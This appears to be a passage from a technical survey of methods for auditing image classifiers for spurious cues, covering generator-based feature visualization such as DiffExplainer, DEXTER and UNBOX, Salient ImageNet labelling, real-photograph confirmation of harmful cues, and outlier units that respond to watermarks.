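A generator can also hide a cue. *DiffExplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) compares the GAN method with its own, which uses a diffusion model. For CaffeNet's "bee" class, the GAN kept drawing bees, while the diffusion model drew flowers with no bee. For "dog sled" the diffusion model drew dogs, snow and trees, and for "flagpole" the flag of the United States. They reason that a GAN can only draw what was in its training data, whereas a search over text covers a broader range of subjects. The range is broader, but a diffusion model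 also learns from a collection of images, so it has its own limits and associations.

Still, the flower picture is better evidence of reliance on context than a mower on grass. If a classifier labels a picture of flowers "bee" and there is no bee in it, then something other than a bee is enough to produce the label. The generator's associations can't account for the label, because they affect what is in the picture but not how the classifier scores it. By the same reasoning, an arm beside a dumbbell is weak evidence that the classifier relies on arms, but a picture of an arm alone that it labels "dumbbell" would be strong evidence. This kind of picture doesn't show which part of it produced the label, which in the "dog sled" case could be the dogs, the snow or the trees.

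### Separating the classifier from the generator

The most direct check is to erase the suspected element, such as the arm holding a dumbbell, from the finished picture and score the picture again. The classifier only receives the image, so it no longer matters how the arm got there. In the toy table, erasing a unit of context gives the right answer for all three classifiers, whichever generator drew the picture. An auditor should also erase the object and keep the context. If a classifier accepts either the arm or the dumbbell, erasing the arm from a picture of both doesn't change the score, and its use of the arm only shows up when the dumbbell is erased. Whatever fills the erased area can also change the score, however.

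Another check is to repeat the search with a different generator. Zhou and colleagues did this with a 2026 method that steers a diffusion model directly from a unit's activation. When they replaced a generator trained on ImageNet with one trained only on 70,000 images of faces, one automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another hardly changed. They concluded that such explanations depend on the chosen generator. Because both scores are for image quality, they don't measure whether a particular cue survived the change. A swap is informative only if the second generator has different associations. Two generators trained on gym photographs will both draw the arm holding a dumbbell. A generator trained on shop catalogues would be a better second choice.

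The third check keeps the generator and changes the classifier. The auditor trains a control model on data in which the cue carries no information about the class, say with arms in half of the photographs of every class, and runs the same search on both models. If the arm appears equally often in both sets of pictures, the comparison gives no evidence that it comes from the audited model. If it appears much more often for the audited model, the generator can't be the reason for the difference.

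Nguyen and colleagues made this comparison with three networks, each trained on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. For the first network's copies, they cut the images into quarters and shuffled the quarters. They swapped the colour channels for the second and blurred the images for the third. They used the same generator throughout, and the pictures for the altered classes came out cut up, oddly coloured or blurry. So the generator's bias towards natural images doesn't fully determine how the pictures look. But the alterations changed only layout, colour and sharpness, so the test didn't cover differences in which objects appeared together.

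An observation in their supplement comes closer. They visualized the "swimming trunks" unit throughout a network's training. Early on, the pictures seemed to show people against blue ocean, but by around 300,000 training steps they had shifted to the garment itself. The generator stayed the same, so the change probably reflects what the network had learned. This is an impression from a video, though, and they didn't measure it.

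Comparing against a control model is less informative when the generator's own association is strong. In the toy table at $\rho = 0.9$, the control model $3o$ gives 0.90 units of context and the audited model $3o + c$ gives 0.95. Nobody could see that difference in a handful of pictures, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the audited model has not learned the context.

### From soft prompts to a verdict

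DiffExplainer searches over the generator's text input. A text encoder normally turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, and DiffExplainer puts free numbers in place of some of the words. This is called a soft prompt, because the numbers needn't correspond to any real word. For a class $k$, the search looks for

$$t^* = \arg\min_t\ \mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(G(z,t)),\,k\big)\right]$$

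where $t$ is the soft prompt, $z$ is the noise the generator starts from, and CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the classifier gives class $k$ a high probability. At each step the program draws fresh noise, generates an image in fewer than ten denoising steps, scores it, and sends the gradient back through the classifier and generator to the prompt. The fresh noise matters because a prompt tuned to a single noise pattern would only work for that pattern. The method needs the classifier's weights in order to compute gradients, but none of its training photographs.

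Pennisi and colleagues also automated the classification of features as core or spurious. For a given class, they take the five most important features in the classifier's last hidden layer and generate ten images for each that raise both the feature's activation and the class score. They then use a segmentation model to find the class's object by name. They count the feature as core if the object covers a large enough share of the images on average, and as spurious otherwise.

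Pennisi and colleagues compared the results with the human labels in Salient ImageNet for 90 classes. When a class's five features were all core or all spurious, agreement was above 80% for living things and also high for other objects. It fell to about 50% for classes with both core and spurious features. They attribute this to the human labels, which are based on heatmaps that can be ambiguous.

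The generator could cause some of the disagreement. Suppose a feature responds only to arms. A generator that associates arms with dumbbells may draw both. The segmentation model will then detect the dumbbell, and the procedure will wrongly classify the feature as core. The opposite error is also possible. Pennisi and colleagues acknowledge that the search sometimes gets stuck and produces unclear images, so a feature for the object itself could look spurious because the generator never drew the object properly.

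They also planted a bias by pairing each of six age ranges with one ethnic group in FairFaces, a collection of face photographs, and training an age classifier on the result. The generated faces showed the planted pairings. This is encouraging, but they present only a set of examples, with no comparison to a classifier trained on unbiased data.

### Turning pictures into a report

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the soft prompt with real words, so an auditor can read what the search found. The prompt is a template such as "a picture of a" followed by blanks. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, chooses a word for each blank. The search adjusts only a list of 768 numbers, placed before the template, that influences BERT's choices. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the resulting prompt, and the classifier scores it. A mathematical technique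 makes each word choice behave enough like a smooth function for gradients to pass through it. Like DiffExplainer, DEXTER therefore needs the classifier's weights but no training data.

The gradient that reached those 768 numbers was very weak, so the program also stored the word with the best average score so far for each blank and rewarded BERT for choosing it again. This addition raised the average success rate of the multi-word prompts from about 12 to about 75 of 100 pictures.

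To write a report, DEXTER generates 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the class. A vision-language model, GPT-4o mini, describes each picture in one sentence. A second copy of GPT-4o mini reads the descriptions and writes an account of what the classifier seems to use, ending with a verdict on whether the class is biased. This second copy isn't given the pictures, so the report can't include a cue that the descriptions leave out.

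Carnemolla and colleagues discuss the "dog sled" class more than any other example. In a version of the ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes, human annotators had labelled all five of the strongest features for this class as spurious. DEXTER's pictures and words for those features agree, and none of the five includes a sled. This is useful evidence about the features, but it doesn't show that the classifier would accept a team of huskies with no sled, or reject a sled in a garage. They also report that 98 of 100 pictures generated from the plain prompt "a picture of a dogsled" get the right label, but Stable Diffusion probably draws dogs, snow and a sled together, so this result doesn't show which of them the label depends on.

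Carnemolla and colleagues tested the final prompts on 30 classes. In 15 of these, the top five features were all spurious, and in the other 15 they were all core. For each prompt, they generated 100 images and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class.

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 ± 38.9 | 86.4 ± 23.8 |
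| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 ± 40.8 | 78.5 ± 34.0 |
| DiffExplainer | 33.2 ± 41.1 | 47.7 ± 44.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 ± 31.2 | 87.9 ± 15.1 |

DEXTER does no better than the class name on classes with core features, but it gains 20 points on classes with spurious features, as one would expect if it finds context that the name alone doesn't bring in. However, scores vary widely between classes, with some succeeding every time and others almost never. If we treat the two sets of 15 scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points. Comparing the prompts class by class would be a fairer test and might give a clearer result.

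A higher count may also occur simply because the longer prompt helps the generator draw the object. This problem affects a follow-up test in which Carnemolla and colleagues added visual cues from each class's report to the plain prompt and counted again. The average rose from 64.7 to 81.1, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 7 to 25 points. Twenty classes improved, seven stayed at 100, and three got worse. The researchers take this as evidence that the reports describe what the classifier uses.

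The individual prompts make that hard to accept in full. "A picture of a puck" scored 0, and adding ice hockey play and confrontations between players raised the score to 79. The classifier may rely on hockey players, or the generator may not have drawn a hockey puck until the prompt mentioned hockey. The largest gain, 81 points, was for "miniskirt", but the added cue, "women wearing miniskirts", repeats the class name. Adding words to a prompt changes the entire picture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one cue.

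### What a planted bias and a misleading start can show

The better evidence comes from two classifiers that Carnemolla and colleagues trained on FairFaces to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on data that overrepresented men among the younger faces and women among the older ones. The other was trained on equal numbers of men and women in each age group. The generator, captioner and report writer were the same for both, so the comparison is close to the control-model check.

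The reports on the biased classifier correctly mention too many men in the younger class and too many women in the older one, and those on the balanced classifier report no bias in either class. However, the report on the biased classifier's younger class lists skin tone and idealized facial features before a "slight focus" on male subjects. An auditor who didn't know which bias had been planted would have had to follow up the other two suspicions as well. The test included only one classifier of each kind, so we can't tell how often the procedure would raise a false alarm.

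The ratings of these reports add less evidence. Human raters gave the reports an average of about 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they had been told whether the classifier was biased before they judged the text. The reports also had an average similarity of 0.90 to reports written from the actual training photographs. However, all of them follow the same template and discuss the same two age groups, so two mismatched reports might also be similar, and Carnemolla and colleagues don't give a figure for that comparison.

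They also tested whether the search recovers from a misleading start. For "tiger", for instance, they set the first remembered word to "lion". Across the 30 classes, prompts found from a misleading start succeeded in 76.8% of pictures, compared with 75.4% from an ordinary start. In one run for "patio", the search moved from words like "head" and "book" through "house" and "courtyard" to "patio".

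They conclude that the output reflects the classifier and not the biases of BERT or Stable Diffusion. The experiment clearly shows that a bad first word doesn't trap the search. But Stable Diffusion drew the pictures under both conditions. If it always puts an arm next to a dumbbell, it does so whatever the first word was, and the test can't detect that bias. In the toy model, this is like changing where the search starts while leaving $\rho$ at 0.9.

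### Auditing through output probabilities alone

DiffExplainer and DEXTER require gradients, so an auditor who can only send images to a commercial service and read the answers can't use them. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by having language models rewrite the prompt.

The search starts from the prompt "a picture of a random object". The diffusion model FLUX.1-schnell generates an image from the prompt, and the classifier returns a probability for the target class. The program compares that probability with a running average of earlier ones to check whether it is rising, and with a fixed threshold to measure how much further it must rise. It turns both results into stock phrases, for example that confidence has improved and only small adjustments are needed. One copy of the language model gpt-oss-120b reads these phrases and suggests changes, and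 another rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words.

The program also keeps a memory of how well individual words score. When a prompt does well, the program splits it into words, has the generator draw each word by itself, and scores those pictures. The five best words form the description of the class. For "dog sled", they might include huskies and snow as well as the sled. Scoring words separately makes sense for finding spurious cues because it tests whether context can activate the class without the object, although the generator may still add the object unasked. A search can take up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds each, or a little over four hours per class.

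Carnemolla and colleagues compared the five words with each class's name, with keywords from captions of its training photographs, and with its validation photographs. The rival methods CLIP-Dissect and WWW label individual neurons with words, using the classifier's weights and a set of photographs.

| Method | Class name (ResNet-50 / ViT) | Training captions (ResNet-50 / ViT) | Validation images (ResNet-50 / ViT) |
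|---|---|---|---|
| UNBOX | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| WWW | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| Random words | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

The search comes impressively close to the right class for a method with so little access, and on the vision transformer (ViT) it beats both neuron-labelling methods on two of the three measures. But none of these scores measures how much the classifier relies on a feature. Similarity to the class name favours words for the object, so a method that correctly found "arm" for "dumbbell" would score lower. Carnemolla and colleagues defend low scores by saying that they may reflect real biases in the classifier. That may be true, but then low scores don't count against the method, while high scores still count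 in its favour. Similarity to the training captions has the opposite defect, because it favours whatever often appears in the photographs, including things the classifier ignores.

The examples are more informative about context. On ResNet-50, water, waves and sea animals often triggered "snorkel" even when the snorkel itself contributed little. DEXTER used a different ResNet-50 and a different generator. Its report on the same class suggested young people and sharks, and adding those to the prompt raised the count from 41 to 94. Both searches found sea life, as one would hope if the result didn't depend on the generator. However, the classifiers and search methods also differed, and most generators would probably associate snorkels with the sea.

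### Why Waterbirds is an indirect test

Both DEXTER and UNBOX report results on Waterbirds, where the background is the known spurious cue. UNBOX reaches a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training. DEXTER reaches 90.5%, and a method that uses the true group labels reaches 89.9%.

These figures come from a new classifier, not the audited one. Before it is trained, CLIP compares each training photograph with the words found for the two classes. Landbird photographs that are closer to the waterbird words go into a group of suspected mismatches, as do waterbird photographs that are closer to the landbird words. The new classifier is then trained with a method that protects the group it classifies least accurately. The search for words needs no data, but this repair needs the labelled training set.

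A good final score shows that the words divided the photographs usefully, but not where the words came from. Anyone who guessed "water" and "forest" without looking at the classifier could run the same steps and would probably get a similar result. And since DEXTER's words do about as well as the true labels, a reader can't use the score to tell good words from perfect ones.

UNBOX's search is especially open to doubt. For this benchmark it starts from "a picture of a bird", and a vision-language model then captions the pictures that the classifier scores highly. The most frequent descriptions include "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. But an image generator prompted for a duck will usually put it on water, and one prompted for a sparrow may well put it on a branch. A classifier that used only the bird could therefore lead to the same descriptions. The language models that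 rewrite the prompt may also have been trained on text about Waterbirds, although general text about ducks would be enough for them to associate ducks with water.

Carnemolla and colleagues defend the starting prompt by arguing that an auditor usually knows what a classifier is for. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address the worry about the generator. Running UNBOX on a classifier trained on images that pair each kind of bird equally often with each background would address it. If "water" still ranked first, it would have to come from the generator or the language models.

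DEXTER's word lists are better evidence than its accuracy score. Its template doesn't mention birds, and neither do the words it found, which were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. If the pictures of a harbour contain no gulls, the classifier must be responding to the background. But a two-class classifier has to assign even an empty sea to one of its classes, so the lists don't show how often the background would override a plainly visible bird. The grey-background experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues measure that much more directly.

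### Guiding the generator without words

A prompt can only reveal cues that words can express. Carnemolla and colleagues report that UNBOX fails on "howler monkey", where the classifier seems to depend on subtle textures in dense foliage. Zhou and colleagues argue more broadly against prompts. On one internal feature of DINOv3, the best picture they could get from DEXTER reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This result covers only one feature and comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, but it fits the idea that many internal features have no short verbal description.

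Their alternative, EnergyDPS, does without a prompt. At each denoising step, it nudges the unfinished image in the direction that raises the unit's activation. The aim is to draw samples from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, s(x)\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is the generator's own distribution of images, $s(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the activation counts. In the rating study where MACO's pictures averaged 1.92 out of 4 for clarity, EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95.

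The generator's associations are still there in $p(x)$, but the formula makes it possible to work out their effect. Take pictures that contain a dumbbell, and suppose that adding an arm raises the activation by $\Delta$ with everything else unchanged. Then

$$\frac{q(\text{arm})}{q(\text{no arm})} = \frac{p(\text{arm})}{p(\text{no arm})}\; e^{\beta\Delta}$$

If the generator normally draws an arm in 90% of its dumbbell pictures and the unit ignores arms, 90% of the guided pictures will also have arms. With $\beta = 1$ and $\Delta = 2$, the share rises to 98.5%. In either case, an auditor who looked at ten guided pictures would see arms in nearly all of them. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs to compare guided pictures with unguided dumbbell pictures from the same generator, using a few hundred of each to distinguish 90% from 98.5% with any confidence. Even then, pictures with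 arms also tend to contain people and gyms, so the difference may not be due to the arm alone.

Adding a second target can also change the picture while the unit's response stays almost the same. Zhou and colleagues steered the generator with both an internal feature and a text description. As they increased the weight on the text, the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18, but the pictures changed completely. DiffExplainer's test for core and spurious features similarly raises a feature and a class at the same time, so some of what it draws may be there only for the class.

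A generator that draws only natural-looking pictures will tend to leave out patterns that hardly ever occur in photographs, such as a faint texture left by image compression, even though a classifier may respond to them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss evidence of this kind. Images optimized pixel by pixel are harder to read, but they can contain these patterns.

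## Which spurious cues have such audits found in ordinary models?

Images optimized pixel by pixel on an ordinary network are often too noisy to read. For the largest audits of image classifiers, researchers kept the drawing method but switched to a network trained to resist small changes to its input. They used this network's features to find candidate cues in ImageNet, then tested ordinary networks on the same cues. They found several hundred cues that nobody had planted, such as water for "drake" (a male duck), graffiti for "freight car" and twigs for "indigo bunting".

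### Readable pictures from robust networks

In robust training, also called adversarial training, the network learns from the worst small distortion of each photograph instead of from the photograph itself:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2 \le \rho} \ell\big(h_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\rho$ limits the size of the distortion. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) used a ResNet-50 trained this way with $\rho = 3$ in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit allows a typical change of less than 0.01 in each of an image's roughly 150,000 values, which a person would hardly notice.

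The static that excites ordinary units consists of changes about this small. In robust training, any feature that static can activate will cause errors, so the network learns to do without it. The remaining features respond mostly to larger patterns, so the optimizer has to draw something visible to excite them. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, similarly suggest that ordinary networks produce unreadable pictures because they may rely on features that people can't make sense of.

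But the auditor is now looking at a different and weaker classifier. Neuhaus and colleagues list ImageNet accuracy of about 58% for a robust ResNet-50 and 81% for an ordinary one. A robust network may also rely more on context. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how object size and position affect ImageNet classifiers, cites earlier work in which adversarial training increased reliance on spurious features. So a cue found in a robust network is only a candidate until someone tests it on the network people use.

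Singla, Nushi and colleagues used pictures they called "feature attacks" to help explain the errors of an ordinary ResNet-50. To make each one, they started from a photograph that already activated the chosen feature and ran 500 steps of activation maximization on it, which exaggerated whatever the feature responds to. For each class, they used a small decision tree to find robust features that separated the network's errors from its successes. The network misclassified 31% of "purse" photographs overall, but 42% of those in which a feature for buckles was weak. Its "Rhodesian ridgeback" predictions were wrong 21% of the time overall, but 32% of the time when a feature for dog collars was weak.

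These are correlations between features and errors, and photographs of purses without a visible buckle may be harder to classify for other reasons. A buckle is also part of many purses, so Singla and colleagues distinguish spurious features like the collar from features that belong to the object but that the model relies on too much.

Singla and Feizi pointed out that this approach misses cues that appear in nearly every photograph of a class. A network that relies on such a cue will make few errors, so a search that starts from errors won't find it. The dumbbell is an example, because relying on the arm caused no errors in training.

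### What people labelled as spurious

For Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi chose features by how much they contribute to a class, whether or not the network makes mistakes. For each class, they averaged each feature's activation over the images that a robust ResNet-50 assigned to the class, multiplied that average by the feature's weight in the class logit, and kept the five features with the highest products. They did this for 232 classes, chosen largely because various models classified them with especially high or low accuracy.

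For each feature, crowd workers saw the five photographs that activated it most, a heatmap on each showing where the activation came from, and the feature attacks. They also saw a definition of the class and a few ordinary examples. They then judged whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Features judged to be a separate object or background counted as spurious. The feature attacks were included for cases where the heatmap covered too much. In one example, the heatmap covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it, but the wires grow in the feature attack.

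The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. Spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the first three, so checking more than five features per class would probably reveal others.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. People labelled 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs as spurious, and these pairs covered 357 classes. The cues include rippling water for "otter", human hands for "rhinoceros beetle" and a flame in the dark for "lighter", as well as the cues for "dog sled" that DEXTER's pictures later matched.

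They also checked whether each feature's heatmap marks the same thing across a wider set of photographs, the 20% of the class's images that activate the feature most. It did for 95.3% of the pairs, which is good evidence that five photographs are enough to tell what a feature responds to. The figure doesn't measure how many labels are right, since a heatmap can mark the flame consistently while people disagree about whether a flame is part of a lighter.

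Flowers are core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly", though a single feature detects them in both. Snow is likewise core for "ski resort" and spurious for "husky". Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of their spurious features were core for some other class.

Robust training takes a lot of compute, so they also tried reusing features already learned from ImageNet and fitting only a new last layer on other datasets. On CelebA, the photographs that most strongly activated some features suggested that skin colour, as well as gender, was a cue for hair colour. On UTKFace, a face dataset not designed to test for spurious cues, they found a suit and tie for "male", the colour pink for "female" and glasses for "Indian". These results are observations from top and bottom photographs for a newly fitted layer, so they are good leads but weaker evidence than the tests on ImageNet.

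### Do ordinary networks use these cues?

Singla and Feizi tested ordinary networks by adding noise to the part of a photograph that the heatmap marks. With $z$ as random noise and $m$ as the heatmap, scaled from 0 to 1, the altered image is

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

so regions outside the heatmap hardly change. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognized 95.4% of the "drake" photographs. Noise on any one of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, and noise on any one of the core features, such as the bird's head, by at most 4.6. That is a striking difference for a class where accuracy alone would raise no suspicion.

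The results across classes are less clear. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This count is fairly generous, since one such pair of features is enough for a class to qualify. Averaged over classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones. Singla and Feizi reasonably conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two, but noise also adds texture, and some of the loss may come from that rather than from damage to the cue.

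Wang and colleagues sorted each class's unaltered validation images by how strongly the class's spurious features were active, then compared accuracy on the ten highest and the ten lowest. All 89 models they tested were less accurate when the cues were weak, by roughly 10 to 30 points. The gap also tended to be large for the same classes in different models. It had 3.1 times as much variance across classes as across models, and the correlation between two models' class-by-class gaps averaged 0.69. This is the best reason to think that cues found in one robust network are informative about other networks, and it suggests that reliance on these cues depends more on the training data than on the network's design.

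Harder photographs are an unlikely explanation for the gap, though they have to be considered here as with worst-group accuracy. When Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer of five models on the 100 training images per class with the weakest cues, the gap shrank to below 5 points and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class didn't close the gap. If the photographs were simply too hard, a new last layer could hardly have shrunk the gap this way.

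In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was lower when the spurious cue was prominent. For "car wheel", it was 54.2 points lower when the body of the car was prominent, because the photograph then shows a whole car and the network predicts one of ImageNet's several car classes. Many such photographs contain two objects that could each justify a label, so part of the drop is due to a fault in the labels rather than in the models.

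### Photographs of the cue without the object

None of these tests shows whether the cue alone is enough to make a model predict the class. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for cues that can do this, which they call harmful, and confirmed them with real photographs.

They looked at combinations of features instead of single ones. For class $k$, they multiplied each last-layer activation by its weight in the class logit and ran a principal component analysis on the results for that class's training images. This finds the directions along which photographs of the class differ most, so a group of photographs with a feeder in them can show up as a component of its own. The logit then splits into one contribution per component, plus a constant:

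$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{const}$$

To visualize component $l$, they started from a plain grey image and maximized $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ within a fixed limit on the total change. Of the 128 components with the most variance, they kept the ten whose pictures the robust classifier most confidently assigned to the class. The grey start matters because context in a starting photograph can survive the optimization, as the milk can on its table suggested. A feature attack on a photograph of a feeder will contain a feeder regardless of the network, but a feeder that appears on plain grey must have been produced by the optimization.

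A machine-learning researcher reviewed all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. The researcher counted a component as spurious if its picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five strongest training photographs all showed the same thing, and the heatmaps were mostly outside the object. A second person then removed the doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

To confirm the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by how strongly they activated a spurious component, and looked for ones that showed the cue without the object. For some classes they needed extra photographs from Flickr. Four classifiers, three of them ordinary, all predicted "freight car" for graffiti with no train, "koala" for plants with no koala, and "hummingbird" for feeders with no bird. Some of the feeders had clearly visible bees on them, and the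 classifiers still predicted "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Similarly, they predicted "fireboat" for photographs of fountains because of the jet of water.

This is much stronger evidence than a visualization, because the photographs are real and the model labels them with an object they don't contain. It still doesn't show which part of the photograph causes the label, as with DiffExplainer's flowers without a bee. Many of the "hummingbird" photographs that the search returned showed red flowers rather than feeders.

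They then built a test set with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. They scored each classifier by AUC, which here is the chance that it gives the class a higher probability on a random ordinary test image of the class than on a random photograph of the cue alone. The AUC is 1 if the classifier always gives the real object the higher probability, and 0.5 if it can't tell the two kinds of image apart.

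| Classifier | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC over 100 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 86.0% | 0.917 |
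| ViT-L, CLIP | 2 billion captioned images, then 1,000 classes | 88.2% | 0.912 |

The larger ImageNet has separate labels for things like bird feeders and eucalyptus, which probably explains much of the improvement. A network that has learned "feeder" as its own class is less likely to classify feeders as "hummingbird". But two classes remained badly affected: "flagpole", where the cue is the American flag, and "bookshop", where the cue is a shopfront.

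The scores don't measure how often these mistakes happen in practice. The test included a photograph only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had already misclassified it. One of the four was the robust ResNet-50 at the top of the table, so its score is low partly because of this selection. The ViT models weren't used in the selection, so their scores are a fairer guide to how far the cues carry over.

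Neuhaus and colleagues also reduced the effect by editing the logit, setting a spurious component's contribution to zero whenever it would have raised the class score. The robust network's AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy fell by 0.6 points. This supports their interpretation of the components, because removing components unrelated to the cues should not have helped.

The list from Neuhaus and colleagues overlaps only partly with the one from Salient ImageNet and its extension. The earlier work had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in the test. One of the 46 is "dumbbell", yet at least two of the four classifiers give that label to some photographs without a dumbbell. The earlier search of the five strongest features had missed the cause. For "hummingbird", Neuhaus and colleagues ran both methods on the same robust network. The five strongest single features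 all picked out similar photographs and none corresponded to the feeder, while the components separated it out. Finding no spurious cue in a class is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

### Cues pasted into photographs

Researchers can also confirm a cue by adding it to a photograph of something else. Wong and colleagues did this with an ordinary ResNet-50 after simplifying its last layer. Normally every class draws on 2,048 features, too many to inspect, so they refitted the layer with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. This left 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

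To name the cues, they showed crowd workers six photographs that strongly activated a feature, three from each of two classes. They asked whether the photographs shared a pattern and whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. Using two classes was sensible because photographs of ballplayers have a lot in common with each other but may share only a chain-link fence with photographs from an unrelated class. Workers could name the shared pattern in 20% more cases for the simplified layer than for the original.

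Wong and colleagues then edited photographs by hand. Adding a chain-link fence changed the prediction from other classes to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel". The edits consistently changed the simplified network's prediction but only sometimes changed the original network's. Simplifying the layer made the cues easier to find, and it may also have made the network depend more on each one.

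In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) used feature visualization more directly on InceptionV1, an ordinary network from 2014. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded one layer's activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a two-dimensional map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, and drew a picture for the average activation in each cell. They also estimated which classes each cell supports. Cells that show people, for instance, support "hammer" and "flute", though few ImageNet classes are about people.

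An auditor can use the map to compare two similar classes. In a comparison of "wok" with "frying pan", the "wok" side showed something like noodles, and pasting noodles onto a photograph of a frying pan moved the model's answer towards "wok". The other two examples with an explanation aren't really about context. A baseball helps turn a grey whale into a "great white shark" because one detector responds to both red stitching and a shark's mouth, and the third example relies on a similar resemblance between air tanks and steam locomotives.

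Carter and colleagues tried ten patches on 1,000 photographs each. The model reclassified about two in five photographs as the target class, and about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size for the patch. They compared each patch with one of random noise to check that it wasn't just covering up the original object. The experiment does test predictions that people made from visualizations, but the researchers chose examples that worked, and most of the success rate may come from resemblances rather than from things that occur together.

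### Units that respond to watermarks

All these audits look for cues one class at a time. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) instead looked for units that behave unlike the rest of their layer, on the theory that a unit for something irrelevant to the task will stand out. It examined ordinary networks and found suspect units without using photographs.

For each unit $i$, they drew a few pictures by activation maximization, showed them to every unit in the layer, and collected the average responses in a list $r_i$. The distance between two units depends on the angle between their lists:

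$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \cos(r_i, r_j)}$$

A standard outlier test then picked the most isolated 1% or so of units. In ResNet18, the pictures for one of these units looked like Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues confirmed this by adding random characters to ordinary images. The unit's activation separated the marked images from the unmarked ones with an AUC of 0.94, and its nearest neighbouring units responded similarly. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, but some of its photographs carry them. When the researchers fed the pictures for this group of units back into the network, it usually answered "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". Earlier work had tied Chinese watermarks to "carton".

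Bykov and colleagues found more units for Chinese characters in MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, and one for Latin text in DenseNet121. The Latin unit still detected text after further training on chest X-rays, with its AUC falling only from 0.84 to 0.81. This could matter in a hospital, since X-rays often carry printed markers, but the unit may not influence the diagnosis. The study measured detection and not the effect on predictions, so it shows that the networks represent text but not whether they rely on it.

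Being an outlier is also only a rough sign that a unit responds to a spurious cue. In a CLIP network, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, but the others seemed to detect natural but rare things. If many units in a layer respond to watermarks, none of them will stand out.

### What the synthetic pictures added

In most of these audits, people saw synthetic pictures, photographs and heatmaps together, so it is hard to tell how much the synthetic pictures helped. They clearly help when the auditor's photographs don't include what the unit responds to. Bykov and colleagues give the example of a unit in CLIP, whose training data is not public. The unit's optimized picture shows Star Wars imagery. ImageNet has none, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most are misleading about what it responds to.

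The case for feature visualization is weaker when the training photographs are available. Neuhaus and colleagues write that the components and their strongest photographs are "in principle sufficient" to identify spurious features, and that the synthetic picture mainly helps to judge how harmful one is. A synthetic picture that shows only a feeder but is confidently classified as "hummingbird" suggests that the feeder is enough for that prediction, but they also tested this with real photographs, which are better evidence. Wong and colleagues found the fence and water cues using annotators who labelled the patterns from photographs alone.

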